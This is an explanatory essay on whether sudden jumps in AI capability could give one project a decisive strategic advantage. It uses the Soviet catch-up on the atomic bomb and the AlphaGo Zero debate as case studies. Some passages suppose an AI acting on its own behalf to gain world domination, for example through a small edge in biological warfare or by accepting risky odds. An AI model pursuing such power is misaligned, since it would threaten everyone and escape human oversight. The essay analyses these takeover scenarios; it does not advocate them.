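# Whether sudden jumps in AI capability put a single developer ahead

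## How a sudden jump is supposed to produce a single leader

Several companies and a few states are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers disagree about whether one of them could end up far ahead of the rest. A common argument for expecting a single leader is that if AI progresses in sudden jumps, whoever makes the big jump will have a system that nobody else can match, and may use it to gain lasting control of a market or, in the extreme case, the world. Critics reply that several developers can make the same jump at about the same time, and that ideas leak to competitors. Other writers agree that one developer might get far ahead but think it could happen without a jump.

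The argument belongs to a longer debate about *takeoff*, the passage from AI at roughly human level to AI far above it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined many of the debate's terms in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). One is *decisive strategic advantage*, a superiority in technology and other areas large enough to allow complete world domination. A developer could do its competitors a good deal of harm with a much smaller advantage. In this debate, a *project* is a company, laboratory or state programme that develops AI under one direction and can keep its findings to itself. The *frontier* is the best capability that any project has reached at a given date.

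### Jumps and leads

The research group AI Impacts studies the history of technology for clues about AI, including in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can). It defines a jump, or discontinuity, as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level that past progress would predict. The size of a jump is the number of years it would have taken to make the same improvement at the earlier rate. Computer chess, for example, made a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare. AI Impacts had verified around five of them across all technologies and knew of several other likely cases.

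The measure is somewhat subjective because AI Impacts uses judgement to choose which trend to extrapolate. The group also excludes the first appearance of a new kind of thing, because a step from nothing to something is infinitely large on this scale. The definition of a jump compares an advance only with past progress and not with rivals' progress, which is the important point for the argument about leaders.

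The speed of progress can affect the size of a lead, depending on how the lead is measured. The *lead in capability* is the difference in level between leader and follower on the same date. The *lead in time* is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. If a follower takes the same path six months behind a leader who advances 1 unit a month, the lead in capability is 6 units. If the leader speeds up to 10 units a month, then after six months the lead in capability is 60 units, though the lead in time is still six months.

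AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, so a five-year jump is an improvement that would have taken the field five years at its old pace. How long the leader stays ahead depends on the *replication time*, the interval from one project's advance until a rival matches it, by copying or by its own discovery. This interval can't be predicted from the size of the jump. If a rival learns the technique behind a five-year jump in three months, the leader was ahead by three months.

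### Three premises and three replies

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) suggest that a company that made a sudden leap could gain a large advantage, because the next best system would be years behind at the field's earlier rate of progress. They present this as a hypothesis, not as their own forecast. They give the example of a company today whose tools for cyberattack and cyberdefence were over a decade ahead of those in use. The example is striking partly because the reader pictures the company's rivals standing still.

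To get from a jump to a single leader, one needs three premises:

1. **Sole arrival.** One project makes the jump before anybody else.
2. **Slow copying.** Rivals cannot reproduce the jump soon.
3. **Timely use.** The leader uses its advantage, or compounds it into a bigger one, before the rivals catch up.

Each of these conditions can fail on its own. Two laboratories might announce the same breakthrough in the same week. A laboratory might make a breakthrough alone but lose its secret within a month. Or it might keep the secret for years and find that the advantage doesn't change its position much.

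Critics who expect several developers to reach a breakthrough at about the same time reject the premise that only one will. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) says that an argument from breakthroughs makes sense only if one side alone has made them, and that the products of a breakthrough may instead go to everyone. Somebody is nearly always first, if only by a few days, so the premise has to mean "first by long enough to matter". How long that is depends on how quickly the leader can act.

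Critics who stress that ideas leak deny that copying is slow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out a sceptical case in which more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it. A follower can also use *distillation*, which means training its own model on the outputs of the leader's model. It can collect these outputs through the ordinary customer interface, and the training copies some of the leader's ability. A state might also steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a five-level security scale, on which a developer at the top level can hold off the best-resourced state attackers. The general belief in 2025 was that AI companies were at level 2 or 3. A thief would still need the skill to run the stolen model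 and improve on it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that developers may use AI to tighten their security.

Bostrom also considered imitation, and thought it worked against the leader, but not necessarily more strongly as the lead widened. A follower who is too far behind may not understand what the leader is doing, or may have equipment that can't use the newest methods. Even a rival that watches the leader closely might need many months to switch to a better approach. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) online reading group discussion of this chapter, one participant could not see why switching would take so long, since somebody with access to the leader's code could presumably just run it. Another answered that the follower might take a while to accept that its own technology was going to lose, and that the code might suit only the leader's machines. The delay also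 depends a good deal on what has leaked, because a research team's working knowledge takes longer to transfer than a file.

Secrecy can also delay copying, because rivals cannot copy a discovery they have not heard of. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes a separate scenario in which capability rises quickly inside laboratories with little immediate effect on the economy, and outsiders learn little until a developer decides to release something. Rivals may still make the discovery themselves. Bostrom's example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Cryptographers in Britain's communications security service knew two of its central ideas from the early 1970s and kept them secret, which gave them a lead of a few years before academics found the same ideas in 1976 and 1978.

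The remaining questions are whether a project would use its lead in time and how far ahead it has to be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of capability. People who favour racing to AGI seem to think that some level N gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over everybody below it, even rivals at level N − 1. But a decisive advantage might require a project to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15, in which case moving up one level would not be enough.

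Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in a guest contribution to Grace's reading group that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano, a sceptic about single leaders, thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. A reader objected that a project does not need half the world's output if it can overpower a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the project smaller than the world's militaries, and that the outcome again seemed to depend on whether capability could jump rapidly and unexpectedly.

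Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that a much smaller lead might give a decisive advantage, at least to an AI acting on its own behalf. Where attack is easier than defence, a fairly small edge in one crucial skill, such as biological warfare, might be enough. If so, the size of the general lead matters less than which skill the leader is ahead in.

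The reply that a lead can grow through smooth progress is consistent with all three premises. It is an objection to the converse belief, that a single leader needs a jump. AI Impacts came close to this belief when it wrote that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires some large discontinuity. Sotala holds that a "hard takeoff", a rapid rise to superhuman intelligence, would be sufficient for such an advantage but not necessary. Askell and colleagues allow in a footnote that rapid progress without jumps might give one developer a decisive advantage. Grace observed that a large gap between the best project and the second best could come from an abrupt jump, from extremely fast progress, or from one project growing consistently faster than the others for a time. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, proposed a mechanism in which the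 leader hoards its ideas, though Kokotajlo's own *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* reports an important flaw in one of the key arguments. If a single leader can emerge without a jump, evidence that AI never jumps would not be enough to show that developers will stay close together.

### Bostrom's argument is about speed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether a single project leads depends on how long a takeoff lasts compared with the time between the first and second projects. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, and projects are typically months apart, the first will finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. A takeoff of months or a few years could have either outcome. To estimate typical gaps, Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, including the hydrogen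 bomb and satellite launches, and found that the nearest follower came between one and sixty months after the leader.

Smooth progress can also produce a single leader if it is steep enough. Bostrom shows that this can happen even when two projects' takeoffs overlap. Suppose a project takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before the follower. Each project takes nine months to reach the *crossover*, the point at which the AI itself starts to contribute more to its own improvement than people do. Progress is faster after that, and the project finishes in three more months. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover in month 15.

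Bostrom also gives a formula for growth of this kind. Let *I* be the capability of the system and *c* the constant effort that people put into improving it. The system adds effort equal to its own capability, and each unit of effort achieves more the more capable the system already is. The rate of growth is then

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) · *I*.

Bostrom sets *c* so that capability doubles every 18 months as long as people do all the work. From the crossover, where *I* = *c*, the next doubling takes 7.5 months and a thousandfold gain takes just under 18. Suppose two projects follow this curve, with one always six months behind the other. When the leader reaches the crossover, the follower has about 80 per cent of its capability. By the time the leader has made its thousandfold gain, the follower is at a little under four times the crossover level, so the leader is more than 250 times as capable.

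Bostrom offers the formula only as an illustration, and his conclusion depends on the assumption that feedback is this strong. AI Impacts says such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step is only slightly faster than the one before, though it might look much like one to people. But it notes that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry instead that the faster AI improves itself, the more likely people are to lose control of it, in which case no company or state would hold the advantage.

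### Sudden progress and concentrated progress

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) defines fast, discontinuous and concentrated takeoffs separately. A takeoff is fast if it takes little time, discontinuous if it exceeds what earlier trends would have suggested, and concentrated if one actor comes out of it with far more powerful AI than anyone else. A takeoff can therefore be fast without being discontinuous or concentrated. The economist Robin Hanson holds roughly this combination of views. Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months, but expects no project to get far ahead of the others. One reason Hanson gives, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, is that the high-level design of AI systems has made only a modest difference to their performance.

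Other writers don't separate whether a jump is sudden from whether only one project makes it. A summary of Christiano (2018), *Takeoff speeds*, contrasts a breakthrough in a small group with a continuous acceleration across the wider economy or a large firm, which leaves no obvious place for a breakthrough that many groups share. The web page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* goes further and defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else in the world combined. Under that definition, a jump that five projects make in the same month would not count as a discontinuity, and critics could not state their position. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose scenario of a single self-improving AI is the best-known picture of a jump with one winner, was more careful. His *New report* (2013) treats whether an intelligence explosion would be local to one project or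 global across the economy as a separate question.

### A worked example

An invented example shows what a jump does and doesn't contribute to a lead. At first, every project gains 1 unit of capability a month. In month 0, one project makes a discovery that adds 7 units at once, equal to seven months of past progress, and speeds up its later work to 1.5 units a month. Its rivals continue at 1 unit a month until they copy the discovery *R* months later. They then gain 7 units at once and also move at 1.5 units a month.

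By month *R*, the leader has gained 7 + 1.5*R* units since just before the jump. The rivals, once they have copied the jump, have gained 7 + *R*. The difference is 0.5*R* units, and it stays constant because everyone now advances at the same pace.

| Replication time (*R*) | Gap just before copying | Gap after copying | Lead in time after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.5 units | 1.5 units | 1 month |
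| 12 months | 13 units | 6 units | 4 months |

The size of the 7-unit jump doesn't affect the last two columns. A jump of 70 units would have left the same gap after copying. That gap equals the replication time multiplied by the speed-up, so if the discovery had given no speed-up, copying would have closed the gap entirely, whether it took three months or twelve.

The size of the jump does matter until rivals copy it. If copying takes a year, the leader is between 7 and 13 units ahead during that year. If 7 units are enough to do something irreversible, rivals will copy the jump too late to prevent it. This is the premise of timely use, and it explains why someone can accept all of the arithmetic and still worry about a decisive strategic advantage.

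The result in the example depends partly on two assumptions. The first is that the discovery adds 7 units to whatever capability its user already has, as a better training method might. A stolen model would only bring the thief up to that model's level. After twelve months the rivals in the example have gained 12 units by their own efforts, so stealing the leader's model from month 0, which is at 7, would not help them. The second assumption is that the speed-up is fixed. If it grew with capability, as in Bostrom's formula, a one-month lag could turn into a much larger lead in capability.

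### What each side assumes

Much of the disagreement is about secrecy, replication time, compute (the processing power used to train and run AI) and feedback. Ben Hoffman argues in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that the foremost project could at some point have a substantial advantage over its nearest rival if leading projects keep their algorithmic progress secret. Compute and feedback are connected because the effect of a feedback loop depends on what the AI is improving. According to Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a loop in which AI improves chips would spread power among the owners of algorithms, the owners of chips and the semiconductor supply chain, which spans the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A loop that includes the whole industrial base would spread power more widely still. A single project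 is most likely to keep a loop to itself if the loop needs only software.

| | Those who expect a jump to produce one leader | Their critics |
|---|---|---|
| **Secrecy** | The leader can hoard the discovery. | Papers, departing staff, products and theft carry it to rivals. |
| **Replication time** | Rivals need longer to match the jump than the leader needs to exploit it. | Rivals copy it quickly, or were about to make it themselves. |
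| **Compute** | Rivals lack the machines to follow, or the leader improves its software so much that machines matter less. | Several projects have enough, and further growth depends on suppliers that no project controls. |
| **Feedback** | Better AI speeds up AI research, so a short lead compounds. | The speed-up is weak or soon fades, or rivals acquire it along with the discovery. |

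## The atomic bomb: a four-year monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the following month. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For the 49 months between the two tests, only the United States had a weapon thousands of times as powerful, weight for weight, as any earlier explosive. The bomb is the clearest case on record of a very large jump by a single project. Britain and Canada took part in the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, but the United States controlled the weapons.

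### The size of the jump

AI Impacts estimates in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* that the atomic bomb was equivalent to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The group compared explosives by the weight of TNT needed to match a given weight of each. It collected figures from gunpowder onwards, assumed that the best explosive had improved exponentially, and calculated how long the same growth would have taken to reach the Nagasaki bomb.

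That growth had been extremely slow. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. That is an increase of about eleven doublings, so an estimate of 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate implies that each doubling used to take about 600 years. AI Impacts still gets more than 3,000 years if it leaves out gunpowder or assumes linear growth.

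Either figure is hundreds of times the ten years above which AI Impacts considers jumps rare. But both are so high partly because explosives had hardly improved for a thousand years, and neither is a good measure of what the bomb let its owner do. The bomb may not have made explosive power any cheaper. AI Impacts puts the cost of an additional early bomb at about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, against roughly $10,400 for a ton of TNT. These are weak estimates, and the second covers only the explosive filling of a conventional bomb. If they are roughly right, the United States could put far more explosive power into one aircraft but couldn't buy much more of it for the same money.

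Grace points out that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually have in mind a nuclear pile, which goes quickly from nearly inert to extremely reactive as one adds material. AI Impacts attributes the jump in explosives mainly to the enormous difference between chemical and nuclear energy. The 7,000-year jump is therefore no evidence that AI will improve itself in a runaway chain reaction.

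### How the Soviet Union caught up

Several countries had the idea of a bomb at about the same time. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of highly enriched uranium, not the tons others had assumed. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History) that two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton, started from a paper Peierls had published and arrived at ten kilograms. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a study by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that Soviet nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940 was as advanced as any country's. Britain decided in 1941 to build a bomb, and Germany looked into one but didn't go ahead. Only the American-led project produced a bomb during the war.

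The German invasion of June 1941 nearly stopped Soviet work. That October a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible within a few years. Moscow did nothing with it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a research project only in September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, who became its scientific director, read the British report that autumn and judged a bomb much more feasible than he had thought. Even so, Holloway estimates that the project had only about a thousand people in early 1945.

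The most valuable intelligence came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked with the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a core of plutonium until it detonates. He also reported that plutonium sometimes splits spontaneously, which complicates the design. Soviet physicists could not discover this themselves because they had no plutonium to study.

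Despite all this information, the Soviet Union still had no large bomb programme when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin signed the decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority. In Andrew Higgins's article *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, Khariton, who ran the design laboratory, said the Soviet physicists had been reluctant to drop their own design but now chose the American one because it was known to work. The American papers contained sketches but not all the calculations, and the physicists repeated every calculation in case the papers were false.

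Even with the drawings, the Soviet Union was short of uranium. In spring 1945 the secret police, who ran the mines, could count only 430 tons of available ore, according to *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021). General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had meanwhile secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, the historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. A Soviet search party in Germany found 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951 the Soviet programme employed over 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

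The experimental reactor started in December 1946. The programme then needed a much larger reactor to turn uranium into plutonium, and a chemical plant to separate the plutonium from the used fuel. Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview that problems shut the first production reactor for a year. Enriched uranium, the other possible bomb material, was not ready until 1951. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947. The bomb he and Khariton tested in August 1949 contained 6.5 kilograms of plutonium and followed the American design.

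The United States took about three and a half years to invent the bomb. The Soviet Union already had the design but still took four years from Stalin's decree. The war had devastated the country, but Gordin notes that no later nuclear state has beaten the Manhattan Project's time either. Copying a design saves a country little time if it must build an industry before it can use the design.

American officials had expected a longer monopoly. Groves told Congress in autumn 1945 that another country would need 5 to 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years from 1946. In September 1948, less than a year before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Gordin observes that the people with the most secret information tended to give the longest estimates. Groves had identified the right obstacles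 but wrongly assumed that no government would push a ruined economy hard enough to overcome them.

### How much time the spies saved

Estimates of the time that espionage saved range from 18 months to three years. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, gives the lowest estimate, at least 18 months. The committee's staff reasoned that Soviet scientists could avoid the Americans' mistakes. The United States had built three kinds of uranium enrichment plant before it knew that one method was much the best, and Fuchs had worked on that method. But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so knowing the best enrichment method can have done little to bring forward the 1949 test.

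An essay from the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that spying saved the Soviet programme about two years. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book on the programme, says that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. Khariton told Higgins that it had saved two or three years. If the true figure is in this range, the American monopoly would have lasted five and a half to seven years without spying.

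The higher estimates of the time saved by spying are hard to reconcile with the shortage of uranium. If the programme was waiting for ore and reactors, better drawings of the bomb would not have sped it up much. Spies could have saved more time by helping with the reactors, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought that two other physicists, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, had been in a position to do so, though it admitted that its case against Pontecorvo was speculative. The early estimates also relied on an incomplete list of spies. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reports that Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos, had escaped historians' notice for 70 years. The most useful information was public, because the explosions over Japan showed everybody that an atomic bomb worked.

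### Why the monopoly did not bring domination

For most of the monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | Bombs in the US stockpile | Total force in megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
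| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Other counts are higher. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives 6 bombs for 1945 and 235 for 1949, but even it gives only 32 for 1947, halfway through the monopoly.

The United States also had no long-range missiles, so bombers would have had to carry each bomb through the Soviet air defences. In Katja Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant thought the United States could still have dominated the world by attacking in the first year and replacing its bombs before the Soviet Union could recover. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so it could have survived losing a few more cities and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

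A later Russian study supports the second view. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History about a report on the study from Sarov, the Russian weapons laboratory. The study concluded that the United States could not have won a war against the Soviet Union with the roughly 1,000 fission bombs it had in 1953, but that by 1957, with perhaps 5,000 weapons and the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, it could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. By this estimate, the United States became able to destroy its rival some time after 1953, when the Soviet Union already had its own bombs. The monopoly alone did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, because it first had to manufacture the bomb in large numbers.

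According to Carnegie Quarterly, Stalin knew from Fuchs's information that the Americans had only a handful of bombs. He didn't expect a war soon and decided to show that he would not be intimidated. In 1948, while the United States still had the only atomic bombs, he blockaded Berlin. In Washington, few people knew the size of the stockpile. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the weapons under civilian control, who complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred.

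Some people wanted to use the advantage while it lasted. James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July 1945, believed that the bomb would let him put political pressure on the Soviet Union. The philosopher Bertrand Russell went further in the late 1940s, arguing that the West should threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. The American government proposed such control through the United Nations, but the Soviet Union, which expected its opponents to outvote it there, refused. The United States never worked out a clear strategy for using the bomb to extract concessions, and it did not start a preventive war. Its troops were going home, and the public was tired of fighting.

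It is hard to tell how much of this restraint another leader would show. A participant in Grace's reading group suggested that the United States would probably have declined even a 50 per cent chance of dominating the world if the alternative was its own destruction, but that an AI less averse to risk might accept those odds. The small stockpile would have limited a reckless government too, but the political restraint was specific to the US government after the Second World War.

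The Soviet test ended the monopoly but left most of the American lead in place. Khariton suggested to Higgins that the Soviet Union had no bombs between its first test and its second, in 1951, because it lacked plutonium. By then the United States had 438 bombs. Holloway thinks the Soviet stockpile remained at about a tenth of the American one for most of the 1950s. Replication time, measured to the first successful test, therefore understates how long a follower may need to match the leader's capability.

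### Bostrom's six technology races

Bostrom compared six technologies to estimate typical gaps: the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, satellite launches, human spaceflight, intercontinental missiles, and missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. The shortest gap was in human spaceflight, where the Soviet Union launched Yuri Gagarin in April 1961 and the United States followed in May. The longest was in multiple-warhead missiles, which the United States fielded in 1970 and the Soviet Union about five years later. The atomic bomb's gap of 49 months was near the upper end.

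The length of these gaps depends a good deal on what counts as catching up. The United States tested a ten-megaton hydrogen device in November 1952. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 0.4 megatons that used some hydrogen fuel. It didn't test a design comparable to the American one until November 1955, so the gap could be nine months or three years. Holloway believes Soviet scientists found the later design themselves. Just before the test, they wrote to the leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of the same principle. In this case, independent discovery took less time than copying the atomic bomb had.

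Bostrom's six technologies show that even a rich and determined rival can need years to catch up. We can't infer from them how long a lead usually lasts, particularly among companies, because he picked them for their strategic importance, the same two superpowers came first and second in all six, and several relied on the same rockets.

The comparison also can't show whether a bigger jump gives a longer lead, because Bostrom doesn't record the size of the jumps and AI Impacts doesn't record the leads. Both figures are available for the atomic bomb, where a jump equal to thousands of years of earlier progress gave a four-year lead. Multiple-warhead missiles gave a five-year lead, though they were surely a much smaller advance than the atomic bomb.

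A four-year lead could matter more in AI than it did with the bomb if AI greatly speeds up progress. Shulman (2011) notes that the first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If an intelligence explosion brought a large speed-up, Shulman argues, gaps like these would let the leading state make its monopoly permanent, with far less loss of life and use of resources than the United States would have needed to keep its own. Daniel Kokotajlo also cites the Soviet delay in his argument about AI leads.

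### Plutonium and model weights

Copying an AI system could be much easier than copying a bomb. A participant in Grace's reading group said that a country leaving a shared nuclear project would have to build reactors and obtain fissile material, whereas one leaving a shared AI project might only need to steal some thumb drives. Fuchs could give the Soviet Union only a description of a bomb, which it then had to build. Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself and can copy the file, so they would avoid most of what delayed the Soviet programme after 1945.

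The thief would still need advanced chips to run the model for many users, and usually far more of them to train a better one. Chips are scarce, as uranium was in 1945, but the Soviet Union solved its uranium problem largely by prospecting for more. Gordin explains that uranium had seemed rare mainly because few people had had a reason to look for it. Chips have to be manufactured, so a country without a supply must build factories or persuade somebody to sell. The reactors and separation plants, which took the Soviet Union years to build, may therefore be a better comparison. Until it had more chips, a follower with a stolen model would be in something like the Soviet position of 1950, able to do what the leader does but on a far smaller scale.

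An atomic bomb also doesn't help its owner design the next one, so the United States lacked the kind of feedback that might widen an AI project's lead.

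## AlphaGo Zero and the dispute over whether progress comes in a few large steps

Software should be easier to copy than a bomb, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, is a test case. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced it in October 2017. Within days Eliezer Yudkowsky cited it as evidence that one project could pull far ahead of the rest, and Robin Hanson replied that a single program was very little evidence either way. They disagreed about whether AI improves through a few large advances or many small ones. Meanwhile, other programmers began copying AlphaGo Zero.

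### What AlphaGo Zero did

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. The game has too many possible continuations for a computer to search them all. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, recall that most Go researchers outside DeepMind did not expect a champion-level program soon. The first versions of AlphaGo learned partly by imitating games between strong human players. One beat the European champion in October 2015, and another beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

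*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned Go starting from the rules and random play. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network alone would choose. The program plays whole games against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the player who won. The better network makes the next search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

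DeepMind trained two versions of AlphaGo Zero. The smaller one played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, and at the end of its training it beat that program 100 games to 0. The larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master was an unpublished program that had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

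Silver and colleagues also rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The Lee Sedol version scored 3,739, Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Master used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. More than three-quarters of the improvement from the Lee Sedol version to AlphaGo Zero therefore came while the program still used human knowledge. In DeepMind's tests, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points. One merged two separate networks, and the other used an idea from published research on image recognition.

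### Yudkowsky's reading

About ten years earlier, Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued on a shared blog over "foom", their word for an AI in one place improving so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. As Yudkowsky remembered the debate, Hanson expected AI to depend on much accumulated knowledge about each field and on parts from many specialised companies, so that no single laboratory could get far ahead of its suppliers and competitors.

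In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) thought that AlphaGo Zero fit this picture badly. Centuries of play had given people a large stock of opening sequences and tactics, but a single laboratory, DeepMind, discarded all of it and built a stronger player with a program simpler than its predecessors. Yudkowsky was also impressed that in about two years computer Go had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to a level at which DeepMind hardly bothered with human opponents. Most of his earlier case for foom had relied on AI that improves itself, but he now thought something similar could happen without it. He admitted that he had lost money betting against gains this fast.

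DeepMind's ratings support Yudkowsky's point that design matters, since two design changes raised the program's rating so much. They give less support to the point about human knowledge. Many people were surprised that human games were unnecessary, but removing them accounts for at most a quarter of the gain. Yudkowsky also mentions that AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, but those four ran the finished program when it played. Training used many more, and DeepMind did not disclose the total.

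Go is also unusually easy for a machine to learn by itself, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and always determine who won. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and answered that people had still needed centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. His critics could say that the real world contains many facts that can't be learned just by thinking faster. Yudkowsky wanted them to state this as an explicit assumption and then watch for evidence against it.

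### Hanson's argument about lumps

Hanson replied that same month, arguing that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computer science has produced many of these, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and each does its own task far better than a person. But programmers solve most problems by combining many tools into complicated systems, in which the details matter more than the overall design. Hanson expected broad AI to be built this way too, so a team that found the last missing tool would still not overtake the world. He conceded that both views were hard to disprove. One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero was a case of a complicated system becoming simpler and stronger. Another thought a long series of such cases would be persuasive but a single one was weak evidence.

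Hanson generalized the argument in March 2018. The main reason he sees to expect one AI system to dominate is that AI progress might be unusually *lumpy*, arriving in fewer and larger steps than progress elsewhere. A team that found a big lump might then jump far ahead of the others. Research on innovation suggests that such lumps are unusual, because most of the value comes from many small improvements. Hanson accepts some exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans, but says that computer science and AI have so far followed the usual pattern.

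Hanson sees AlphaGo Zero as a large advance of the kind one should expect now and then. He thinks a single big advance in AI is weak evidence of how often such advances happen, just as a single big earthquake is weak evidence of how often big earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1 advance in 100 is very large if AI resembles other fields, and 1 in 20 if AI is unusually lumpy. Among 100 advances, the chance of at least one very large one is 63 per cent in the first case and over 99 per cent in the second, so seeing one favours the lumpy hypothesis by only about 1.6 to 1. If the very next advance is also very large, that favours it by a further 5 to 1. The AlphaGo of 2016 and AlphaGo Zero are closer to one event than to two independent advances in a row, because the same team built both and reused much of its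 earlier work.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson agreed that AlphaGo was a lump, meaning that progress had not come evenly from all teams at all times. But he thought it was no lumpier than the previous 70 years of computing. He also said that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works, which smooths out its effect.

In March 2016, after the first AlphaGo, Hanson argued that an advance must be both large and general to put one team ahead of the world. A small, secretive team can make a large improvement to one product. A nation's economy grows much more steadily because it combines the work of many teams, and no single innovation matters much to the total. A Go program has the scope of a product, whereas an AI that could do most human work would have a scope more like a nation's. Anyone who expects a single small team to win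 must therefore think it can find advances much larger and more general than software has produced before. Hanson put the chance of this above zero and asked for a dataset of software innovations to help estimate it.

AlphaGo Zero's method was somewhat general. By the end of 2017, DeepMind had applied a version called AlphaZero to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. But in its original form, the method needs a complete description of the situation and a limited list of legal moves, so it can't be used for most human work.

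### The citation test

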